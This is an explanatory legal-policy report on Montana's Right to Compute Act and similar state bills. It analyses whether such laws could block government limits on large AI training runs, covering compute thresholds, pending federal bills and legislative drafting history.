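# Right-to-compute laws and whether they could block restrictions on AI training

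## What a right-to-compute law is and what a training ban would involve

Right-to-compute laws are statutes or constitutional provisions that limit government's power to restrict the private ownership or use of computing. Montana passed the first, and free-market groups promote copies in other states. Since 2025, Montana's statute has allowed government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is the strictest test American courts apply to legislation, and they normally reserve it for laws that restrict rights such as free speech. The operative sentence, in the *Right to compute* section of the Montana Code Annotated (2025), does not mention artificial intelligence, but it may still apply because companies build large AI models by running many computers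 for a long time. The question is whether a law like Montana's could stop a government from banning the development of the most powerful models if it decided they were too dangerous to build.

That depends on which government acts and on what exactly it forbids.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers. Before training, the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips feed the model text and other data, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error. The chips repeat this over trillions of words. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They use "compute" to mean both this arithmetic and the hardware that performs it.

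There are two rough ways to work out the total. One starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model's file, and tokens are the word fragments that the model reads in training. A model with a trillion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The formula fits the simplest designs, and models that use only part of the network for each token need fewer operations. The other way to estimate the total is to start from the chips. Ten thousand chips that each perform roughly 10^15 useful operations a second together perform 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days. So an outsider who knows how many chips a company ran, and for how long, can check what the company declares about its model.

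Those ten thousand chips, with networking and cooling, draw something like 20 megawatts, roughly what 16,000 American homes use. These physical requirements are much of the reason regulators focus on compute. Ideas and software are easy to copy and hide, whereas a big run needs scarce chips, a large power supply and months of time. A developer also knows the size of a run before it starts, but learns what the model can do only later. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a cap affects the few companies at the top, not small users.

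A law can regulate training by attaching duties to any run that uses more than a stated number of operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier AI. California also counts later fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, toward the total. Without that rule, a developer could stop just short of the threshold and continue the training as fine-tuning.

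A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, and laboratories that trail the leaders can copy proven efficiency gains. A threshold that covers only the most capable models this year will later miss equally capable ones unless an agency can lower it.

### What a ban would need in practice

A training ban is a legal prohibition, temporary or permanent, on training runs above a stated size or capability. The most concrete American attempt at one is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would limit both size and capability. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that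 matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one capable of disempowering humanity.

A capability limit like this is hard to enforce in advance because nobody can be sure what a planned training run will produce. The bill's size limit addresses that problem. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more. That is a tenth of the better-known 10^26 threshold, and the ten thousand chips described above would reach it in twelve days. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

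A size limit achieves little unless the government learns of a training run before it finishes, so a ban also needs a reporting requirement. For example, S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to give details of their training and model architecture to a programme in the Department of Energy. Developers who failed to do so, and anyone who deployed such a system without meeting the requirement, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a training ban to work, the government would need the details before the run begins.

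Someone would also have to check compliance with a training ban. Another Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, offers a model for an inspector's powers. It would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill's quarterly reports would cover water, energy, emissions, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and subsidies, but not chips or training runs. An inspector enforcing a training ban would need chip counts, power records and logs of what the machines were doing.

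The Sanders–Casar bill would carry up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A fine alone might not deter a company that spends billions on a model.

### Four levels of government

Limits on AI computing could come from a city or county, from a state, from Congress, or from an agreement between countries.

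Cities and counties control land use, and they have often used that power to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, reported that such restrictions were on the ballot in 40 jurisdictions across 10 states in November 2026, and that voters approved them in nearly every contest. But cities get their powers from the state, and in most matters the state legislature can take them back, although some state constitutions protect some local self-government. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a nonbinding resolution urging Congress to let communities prohibit data centres without being overridden by their state government, Common Dreams reported in *Khanna Introduces 'Data Center Bill of Rights'*.

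States have wider authority over health, safety and property within their borders. New York lawmakers were considering the first statewide ban on data centres, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (American Journal News, 2026). In Texas, the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, said she meant to halt new projects until the state adopts safeguards, according to *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* (UA.News), citing The Guardian.

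The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, valid federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, so state judges must follow them even when state law conflicts with them. But many treaties are non-self-executing, which means that courts cannot enforce them as domestic law until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. An international limit on training would therefore probably apply to American companies through an act of Congress.

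A right-to-compute law is a state law, so it can restrict a city council or a state agency but not Congress. It also only weakly constrains the legislature that passed it, because legislators can ordinarily repeal or amend a statute by passing a new one. Only a provision in the state constitution puts the matter beyond an ordinary vote.

### The strict test and the ordinary one

Courts judge most challenged laws by the "rational basis" test, which asks whether the law has a legitimate aim and whether a reasonable person could think it serves that aim. Suppose a town that wants tidy streets forbids residents to park boats in their front gardens, and a boat owner sues. Tidiness is a legitimate aim, and a reasonable person could think the ban makes the streets tidier. The owner will almost certainly lose, even if the town never studied the question and a gentler rule would have worked as well.

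Now suppose the same town, for the same reason, bans political signs in front gardens but allows "for sale" signs. Because this rule restricts speech based on its subject, the court applies strict scrutiny. The burden shifts to the town to prove that its interest is compelling and that the rule is narrowly tailored to it. The town would very probably lose, because tidiness is unlikely to count as compelling, and a limit on the size and number of all signs would deal with the clutter while leaving people free to speak.

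Courts would normally review a limit on how many computers a company may run under the lenient rational-basis test, unless they accepted that it burdens speech. Montana's legislature made such limits subject to strict scrutiny. Governments sometimes win under that standard when the danger is grave, the evidence is good and the rule is confined to the danger, but they must have their evidence ready when they come to court.

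### Who wants to slow down, and what they would halt

Pressure for limits comes partly from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI systems that do AI research. Its 1,171 signatories work at frontier AI companies and include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They want the option of one and believe the tools for it do not yet exist, which suggests that the reporting and inspection needed for a training ban may not be ready either.

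On 30 November Amodei went further, urging Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. He also proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones. Hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's halting power would depend on what a model can do, so it would forbid nothing until an official used it.

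Other campaigners want to halt all frontier AI development. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign for this, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law. An earlier statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter described it.

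The proposal with the most visible support in Congress is a moratorium on AI data centres, which Sanders wrote and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced in the House. The bill would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre, but it would not stop companies from training models of any size in existing ones. The word "training" appears in its operative part only once, in a ban on exporting computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The bill's definition of an AI data centre covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The freeze would end only when Congress passes laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains and the effects of data centres, and expressly lifts it.

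The moratorium would still slow training eventually, because companies that cannot add or upgrade hardware will run out of capacity if each generation of models needs several times the compute of the last. But existing sites are large, and a company could use more of their capacity for training and less for serving customers. The moratorium would therefore do very little to prevent a particular dangerous training run next year, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would forbid the run.

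Neither bill is close to becoming law. The moratorium went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, official print of S. 4214, 2026). The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the House companion bill, with nine cosponsors, on 24 June (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). On 17 November, sitting and newly elected House Democrats were still urging passage at a press conference outside the Capitol (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers*, 2026). In September, the Los Angeles Times judged the superintelligence bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. All of these bills lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

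The new Congress will be friendlier to a training ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump opposes binding limits and can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted to override, that would require eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed whether federal restrictions on AI should displace the states' own rules.

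## What the Montana Act says and whom it binds

The enrolled bill for Montana's Right to Compute Act, the final text that both chambers passed, is four pages long. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already carried a 2023 law that protects cryptocurrency miners from undue discrimination, according to *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The 2025 Act covers computing of every kind. Seven of its ten sections are now in the state code, and several of the phrases that matter most for AI training are unclear.

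### The findings and the rule

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) opens with five "whereas" clauses, which explain the legislators' motives but create no rights or duties. In one, the legislators acknowledge that technology industry leaders worry that some applications of powerful computing could endanger public health and safety. In the next, they complain that federal and state governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions on private computing. The state code omits these clauses, so a lawyer who wants to rely on them must consult the bill.

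Montana's constitution protects freedom of expression and the right to acquire and possess property. In the Act's findings, the legislature said that these guarantees "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computers. The Montana Supreme Court has the last word on what the state constitution means, and it can disregard this finding. If the court agreed with the legislature, the right would have constitutional protection, but until it rules, the right is only statutory.

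The rule is a single sentence, section 2-10-204 of the Montana Code Annotated. It applies the strict test to government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing privately "for lawful purposes". The word "privately" leaves the state free to set any rules for its own computers.

The clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", in the middle of the sentence, could be a description or a condition. Suppose a county limits a company to 5,000 AI chips on one site. If the clause is a description, the legislature has already decided that limits like this infringe fundamental rights, and the county must immediately justify its rule. If the clause is a condition, the company must first persuade a court that the cap infringes its property or speech rights. That would be hard, because courts usually treat such caps as ordinary economic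 regulation. Under that reading, the Act would add almost nothing, since courts already apply strict scrutiny to most laws that infringe fundamental rights.

The clause makes more sense as a description, because legislators had just found that the constitutional guarantees include a right to computing, and they left the clause out when they stated the rule in the findings. Still, a county's lawyers would probably start with this clause. They might add that "citizens'" does not obviously include a corporation based in California.

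### What counts as computing and what counts as a restriction

The Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) defines computational resources as any tool, digital or analog, that helps anyone compute, store, transmit or use information. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, so the chips and code in a training run clearly qualify. The definition has no size limit, so a laptop and a cluster of ten thousand AI chips get the same protection.

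The definition of "government actions" is nearly as wide, covering laws, ordinances, regulations, policies, conditions, tests, permits and administrative practices. The words "test" and "permit" matter most for AI, because a state agency that required developers to pass a safety evaluation or obtain a licence before a training run would have to meet the Act's strict standard.

The action must also restrict the "common or intended use" of the computing, and under the definition either is enough. Training a frontier model is an intended use because the companies that do it buy the chips for that purpose, though it is hardly a common use, since only a few companies do it.

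It is less clear whether the Act covers reporting duties. If a state required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious accidents but did not restrict what they trained, the Act probably would not apply, because the duty would take some time and money without restricting any use of their computers. The Act might apply if the state forbade each training run until the developer had filed a report, because filing would then be a condition of using the computers. An enforceable training ban would need this kind of advance reporting.

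A moratorium on data centres raises a different problem, because nobody is yet using the computers that would have gone inside. A county could argue that the Act protects the use of computers but not the construction of buildings for them. But legislators included "infrastructure" in the definition of computational resources. They also listed preventing nuisances from data centres among the interests that can justify a restriction, which would have been pointless if they thought rules on data centres fell outside the Act.

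### Which governments the Act binds

The Act binds only Montana's own state and local governments. Its definition of "government entity" covers the state, its counties, cities, towns and other subdivisions, and their departments. It includes no federal body, although legislators complained about both federal and state restrictions in the "whereas" clauses. The findings refer to restrictions by "the government" without qualification, and a lawyer might quote that phrase against a federal agency. That argument would fail because Section 6 of the bill forbids reading the Act as preempting federal law.

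Tribal governments also appear to fall outside the definition, because they are not units of state government. Private companies certainly fall outside it, so a developer has no claim under the Act if a cloud provider refuses to rent it chips for a training run the provider considers dangerous. The Act does not bind the governments of other states, so it would not help a developer whose data centre is in Texas.

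The definition includes "any branch" of Montana's government, so the Act covers the legislature's own statutes. But legislators who want to limit AI training can write an exemption from the Act into their bill. Even without an exemption, courts normally give priority to the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes. The Act is therefore most useful against bodies that cannot amend it, mainly counties and cities, and state agencies that try to regulate computing under older, general powers.

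### Whether a ban would make training "unlawful"

The Act protects computing only "for lawful purposes", which seems to give governments an easy way around it. If a Montana agency issued a rule banning training runs above 10^26 operations, for example, it could argue that the rule made those runs unlawful and that the Act therefore no longer protected them.

If this argument worked, every restriction would be exempt from the Act and the right would protect nothing. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a statute with no effect, so a judge would very probably reject it. The more natural reading is that the purpose must be lawful apart from the challenged restriction. Under that reading, a company that trains a model to sell a legal product can invoke the Act, but someone who uses a computer to defraud pensioners cannot, because fraud is already illegal.

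The phrase would matter more if Congress had already banned large training runs. The runs would then be illegal under a federal law that the Act does not affect, and a Montana agency that refused permits for them could fairly say it was not restricting any lawful use. The developer might reply that its purpose, selling software, was still legal and only its method was not. A judge is unlikely to accept that someone commits a federal crime for a lawful purpose.

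### Companies that rent their compute

AI companies often train models on machines rented from a cloud provider. The Act's definition of "government actions" refers to restrictions on the use of computing by its "owner or invitees". It is unclear whether a cloud customer, which does not own the machines, is an invitee.

The Act does not define "invitee." In property law, the word means someone who enters premises at the owner's invitation, usually for business, such as a shop customer. A cloud customer is a little like a shop customer because it is invited to use the provider's machines for a fee, but the cloud customer never enters the building. A court could decide that legislators had in mind a visitor who uses someone else's computer in person.

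But the customer could also argue that a limit on training restricts the use of its own property, because it owns its training code and the Act counts software and algorithms as computational resources. The operative sentence also protects people who "make use of" computing as well as those who own it. If these arguments failed, the provider could sue in its own name, because renting out the machines is the use it intended for them. A narrow reading of "invitees" would therefore probably not keep a training limit from facing the strict test, since someone would have the right to sue in almost every case.

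### Whether catastrophic risk counts as a compelling interest

The Act defines a compelling government interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The requirement to use the least restrictive means is therefore part of the definition of the interest, and the operative sentence then adds narrow tailoring and demonstrable necessity on top. Legislators gave four examples of interests that qualify:

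- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility under the control of an AI system develops a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances from data centres, such as unreasonable noise that disturbs the neighbours.

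None of these is about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developer's control. But legislators wrote that compelling interests include but are "not limited to" these four. A state defending a training limit would argue that if annoying noise from a cooling system can justify a restriction, then preventing mass deaths certainly can. It could also quote the "whereas" clause about the risks of powerful computing as evidence that legislators had such dangers in mind.

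A developer could make a fairly weak argument that catastrophic risk falls outside the category. Under a standard rule of interpretation, courts read a general phrase in light of the specific examples beside it. Three of the four examples are harms that already happen and that a court can examine, and the other is a requirement to write a policy, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast. But the words "not limited to" are there to keep the examples from closing the category, so a court would very probably let the state argue catastrophic risk. The state would still have to prove that its restriction was "demonstrably necessary", which would be much harder.

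### The one duty on AI users

The Act places one duty on private organisations. When an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the organisation using the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the policy to consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the organisation has already prepared under federal rules is enough.

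The section also names an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, which is almost certainly a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes that standard and its companions. The mistake is harmless because any recognised framework satisfies the section.

The duty is narrow. Legislators took the list of facilities from a trespass law, the Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025). Its 22 categories include refineries, power plants, water treatment works, railway yards and prisons, but it does not name data centres. The duty also applies only if the AI system makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, a phrase that MultiState notes legislators never defined.

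The Act's long list of exclusions covers spam filters, spreadsheets, and systems that answer questions in ordinary language under an acceptable-use policy that prohibits unlawful content. A power company could argue that a chatbot advising its control room is exempt because the chatbot's acceptable-use policy prohibits such content.

The organisation writes its policy after it starts using the system. It has no deadline, does not have to send the policy to anyone, and faces no penalty if it never writes one. The duty falls on whoever uses the AI system, not the company that trained it, so this part of the Act does not regulate training.

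### How someone would enforce the right

The Act does not create a right to sue or provide for damages or penalties. The contents page of the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists seven sections, none of which concerns enforcement.

A company could still use the Act in court through Montana's general procedures. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *2-4-506. Declaratory judgments on validity or application of rules* (2023), a court may declare an agency rule invalid if the rule interferes with the plaintiff's legal rights. A general state statute also lets people ask a court to rule on the validity of a law or ordinance that affects them. If a county prosecuted a company for breaking an ordinance, the company could raise the Act in its defence.

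Because the Act provides no damages, a developer that defeated an unlawful moratorium after eighteen months would get permission to build but no compensation under the Act for the delay. A large data-centre company might still find the lawsuit worthwhile, but a hobbyist with a rack of servers at home probably would not.

The Act's position in the state code might seem to fill this gap. Section 9 of the bill placed it in Title 2, chapter 10, which concerns state agency actions that affect private property, and applied the chapter's provisions to it. The chapter's first part is the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995. That law aims to stop state agencies from taking or damaging private property by accident, without paying for it. The process has several steps:

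1. The attorney general gives agencies guidelines and a checklist for spotting actions that could amount to a taking, as the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-104. Guidelines for actions with taking implications* (2025) requires.
2. Before an agency takes such an action, a qualified person must review it and complete an impact assessment. According to Counsel Stack's *§ 2-10-105 — Impact Assessment* (2026), the agency may act first only to avoid an immediate threat to public health or safety.
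3. If the agency skips these steps, the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-112. Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025) lets the affected owner ask a court to declare the action invalid. An owner who wins also recovers reasonable attorney fees.

The suit and the fees would be valuable to a computing company, but the 1995 law's definitions make it nearly useless for this purpose. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-103. Definitions* (2025) defines "private property" as real property, which includes land and buildings but not chips or software. The law covers only agencies in the state's executive branch, not counties or cities, and only their actions on land, water or other environmental matters. The owner wins by showing that the agency skipped the assessment, whether or not the restriction would pass the strict test.

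A case would fit if, for example, a state agency denied a data centre an environmental permit so harshly that the denial amounted to taking the land. But the 1995 law already covered that case. A company's lawyers could argue that section 9 must have been meant to add something, but Montana's drafters put a sentence of this form in many bills, so it is weak evidence of any special intention.

### How the bill changed on its way through the legislature

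Zolnikov's first draft, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required much more of companies. Anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure would have had to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to review and test a policy each year for running the facility without the AI, including a fallback mechanism.

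Zolnikov requested the amendment that replaced these duties with the present risk management policy, according to the Montana Legislature's file of the amendment. The Senate's energy and technology committee approved the amended bill on 25 February 2025, and the full Senate passed it 50 to 0 on 1 March (Olness and Dietrich 2025, *Senate Bill 212*, Montana Free Press legislative tracker).

A House committee backed the bill 20 to 0, but the full House passed it 61 to 38, largely along party lines, with only three Democrats in favour. Olness and Dietrich list no return to the Senate after that vote, so the Senate had probably settled the final wording before the House took up the bill.

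The amendment also changed the list of compelling interests. In the first draft, the first example was ensuring that people could shut down an AI system controlling critical infrastructure and take back control. The final Act replaced this with ensuring that the facility has a risk management policy. If Montana's environment department now ordered dam operators to install an off switch for their AI, the Act would not automatically recognise its interest as compelling. The department would have to persuade a court that it was, and the operators would point out that legislators had considered a shutdown requirement and dropped it. The department's best reply is that declining to impose a duty on every operator does not mean that the goal is unimportant.

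Two smaller deletions slightly weakened the Act's protection against regulation. The first draft required a compelling interest "in public health or safety", while the final text requires only an interest in protecting the public. A state can therefore cite, for instance, economic harm to its residents, although it must still show that the interest is of the highest order.

Legislators also removed the word "fee" from the list of government actions. A county could therefore argue that it may charge data centres for their use of roads and water without meeting the strict test. The argument is not decisive, because a county would usually impose the fee by ordinance, and "ordinance" is still on the list.

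Several published accounts describe the bill's first draft as if it were the law. In a 2026 blog post urging Michigan to copy Montana, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, says the Montana law requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review. The post also quotes "in public health or safety" as part of the law. Kyrychenko and colleagues also describe annual reviews and fallback mechanisms as current requirements.

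Tracking sites add to the confusion. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025) lists the bill as still under deliberation and includes its shutdown provisions. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) marks it as passed, but the caption still mentions shutdowns.

The format of the intermediate drafts may explain some of these errors. Drafters normally strike through deleted words, but plain-text copies lose the strikethrough. In the second version of the Montana bill, for example, the old shutdown duty runs straight into the policy duty that replaced it, as if both applied. The mistake makes Montana's law look like more of a compromise than it is. It could mislead legislators elsewhere who are considering a similar law, including those working from the model bill of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy group.

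Sources also disagree about when the Act became law. Olness and Dietrich report that Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, as does MultiState. Kyrychenko and colleagues give 17 April, and so does BillTrack50's *MT SB212* (2025). Most likely, Gianforte signed the bill on the 16th and the state assigned its chapter number the next day, since Olness and Dietrich list these as separate events. The Act took effect on approval, so the date would matter only in a dispute about something that a Montana government did on one of those two days.

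### Five measures under the Act

The Act would affect different limits on AI computing in Montana in very different ways:

| Measure | Does the Act reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A county moratorium on data centres | Probably yes | The Act binds counties, and its definition of computing includes infrastructure. The county could cite the listed interest in preventing nuisances, but a total freeze goes well beyond noise control. |
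| A state licence for large training runs | Yes, if an agency creates the licence under existing powers | A permit is one of the listed government actions. If the legislature creates the licence, it can exempt it from the Act. |
| A state safety-reporting law | Probably not | A duty to disclose does not restrict the use of computers. The answer could change if developers had to file before they could train. |
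| A federal ban on large training runs | No | The Act binds only state and local bodies, and section 6 rules out any reading that displaces federal law. |
| A cloud provider's own refusal to host a run | No | The provider is a private company, and the Act restricts only governments. |

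## Bills in other states, their backers and their critics

The campaign for a right to compute grew out of campaigns for access to cryptography and later for cryptocurrency, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. Cryptocurrency miners run computers day and night on calculations that secure a shared digital ledger, called a blockchain, and earn digital coins in return. The computers use a lot of electricity, and their cooling fans are loud. In 2023, Montana and Arkansas passed right-to-mine laws to stop local governments from singling miners out. Arkansas legislators removed most of their law's protections nine months after it took effect.

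### Right-to-mine laws and the Arkansas retreat

The Montana Legislature's *SB 178* (2023) bars cities and counties from imposing requirements on cryptocurrency mining businesses that they do not also impose on data centres. They may not keep these businesses out of industrial zones, or stop people from mining at home except through existing noise rules. A mine already operating may stay even if the county later changes the zoning. The state's utility regulator may not set rates for miners that differ substantially from those of similar industrial users, after accounting for the cost of serving them.

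The main protection for miners is equal treatment with data centres, so a county could restrict both as long as it left industrial zones open to miners. The 2025 Act closes that gap by protecting computing itself.

Arkansas legislators passed their version, Act 851, almost unanimously in April 2023, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *counties race to pass crypto mining limits*. It barred local governments from doing four things:

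- setting special noise limits for home mining;
- imposing requirements on mines that did not apply to data centres;
- rezoning a mine's land without following the ordinary zoning law;
- rezoning land with the intent or effect of discriminating against mines.

Counties hurried to adopt their own limits before the Act took effect in August. Kris Kendrick, a member of Faulkner County's legislature, did not object to mining itself but complained about the noise and "the lack of care for our neighbors". In November the state's attorney general, Tim Griffin, advised that a city or county could not ban new mines and that any ordinance for mines also had to cover data centres. His opinion, which appears in Ezel's *Can an Arkansas city or county ban cryptocurrency or digital asset mining*, left general noise limits in force.

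The same legislature reversed itself during its budget session in the spring of 2024, after two-thirds of each chamber gave the approval needed to take up non-budget bills. The Arkansas Senate's *State and Local Regulations of Data Centers* explains that residents near the mines had complained about constant noise, and that legislators also worried about power failures and about mines whose owners nobody could identify. Chinese military ownership was a particular concern.

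Two laws took effect when the governor approved them on 3 May 2024. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 173 of the Fiscal Session* (2024) deleted three of the four limits on local rules. The remaining limit, in *Ark. Code § 14-1-605*, forbids a local government to rezone a mine's land without following zoning law, which was already required. Mines must now reduce their noise with liquid cooling or a full enclosure, or move to a site that the local government approves, such as one at least 2,000 feet from the nearest home or business. Anyone who owns land within 2,000 feet of a mine can sue to enforce these requirements.

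The second law, the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 174 of the Fiscal Session* (2024), requires every cryptocurrency mine that uses more than a megawatt to get a permit from the state's Oil and Gas Commission. Violators can be fined up to $5,000 a day, and local governments may add their own rules if these are consistent with the state's. Both laws ban ownership of mines by people and companies from certain foreign countries.

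Legislators kept some of the protection they had granted in 2023. Act 173 forbids local governments to ban home mining or require approval for it, but industrial sites lost protection. Right-to-compute laws don't distinguish between home and industrial computing, and a sponsor who wanted to keep protection for ordinary people through a fight over large sites might do well to add that distinction.

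Arkansas's experience with one noisy industry is limited evidence, but the state's legislators passed the 2023 law almost unanimously, and it did not last through its first full year.

### The ALEC model bill

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a non-profit, drafts model laws for state lawmakers. In March 2026 it released an AI policy toolkit with seven model proposals, including a Right to Compute Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

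ALEC's model *Right to Compute Act* is so close to Montana's Act that whoever drafted one must have worked from the other. Montana's probably came first. The February 2025 amendment to Montana's bill added a duty to write a risk management policy for an AI-controlled facility, and listed ensuring that such a facility develops one as an example of a compelling interest. The model has the example but not the duty, so it looks like a shortened version of Montana's text.

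The table sets both beside New Hampshire's HB 1124, the bill that has come closest to making a second state law.

| Provision | Montana Act | ALEC model | New Hampshire HB 1124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional basis | Property and free expression | Property, with a blank for the state's own articles and rights | Property, free expression and privacy |
| Operative rule | Strict test for "government actions" that restrict private computing | Same words | Rewritten to cover any restriction by a "government entity" |
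| Compelling interests | Four examples, not a closed list | Same four | Same four, lightly reworded |
| AI-controlled infrastructure | Users must write a risk management policy | No duty | No duty |
| Federal law | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Place in the state code | Beside the law on takings of private property, whose provisions apply | Beside the state's takings law | A new chapter of its own |

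The main difference is that the model lacks this duty. A state that adopted it would make it harder to regulate the AI that runs a power plant, without requiring even Montana's unenforceable policy from the plant's operator. The legislature could still impose the duty later, and the listed example would help defend it.

Montana's bill placed the Act beside the state's takings law and applied that law's provisions to it, which gives a company a weak argument that it can use that law's remedies. The model keeps the placement, but ALEC also dropped the sentence applying those provisions, so the argument would be even weaker. Like Montana's Act, the model creates no right to sue, so a developer would depend on whatever general procedures the adopting state offers.

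### New Hampshire's two attempts

New Hampshire's drafters fixed a weakness in Montana's rule. In Montana, a county can argue that a developer must first prove that a limit on its computers infringes a fundamental right. The New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) gives the text of the New Hampshire bill, which bars government entities from restricting lawful private computing "or otherwise infringe upon a person's rights" unless they meet the strict test. The word "otherwise" implies that restricting computing is itself an infringement, so a county could not easily make the same argument in New Hampshire. The bill's use of "person" would also help companies more than Montana's "citizens", because "person" in statutes usually includes corporations.

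But the same drafters created a new uncertainty by copying the definition of "government action", which lists permits, tests and conditions, and then leaving the term out of the operative rule. A court would probably still treat a licence for large training runs as a restriction, but the developer would have to argue the point, whereas in Montana it could cite the word "permit".

According to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), a House committee backed HB 1124 by 15 to 0 on 3 March 2026, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill in April and voted 5 to 0 to refer it to interim study, and the Senate agreed on 14 May. Interim study lets legislators examine a bill after the session ends. In the second year of a legislature, it usually means the bill will not pass, because bills do not carry over to the next legislature.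 Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law.

The docket does not record the senators' reasons. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), an advocacy group's tracker, lists 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 in favour. People choose whether to submit testimony, so these counts reflect who was motivated more than what the state's residents thought.

The bill's sponsor, Republican representative Keith Ammon, had proposed a stronger measure in 2025. His CACR 6 would have amended the state constitution, binding later legislatures as well as counties and agencies. Its wording was also much looser. Lee and Castro's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* describes it as a sweeping right for individuals to use computational tools, with no stated exceptions. Judges would have had to decide what restrictions it allowed and whether "individuals" included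 companies. If the legislature had approved it, voters would have decided in November 2026. The House killed it, according to Barkley and Chinault, two policy directors at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank.

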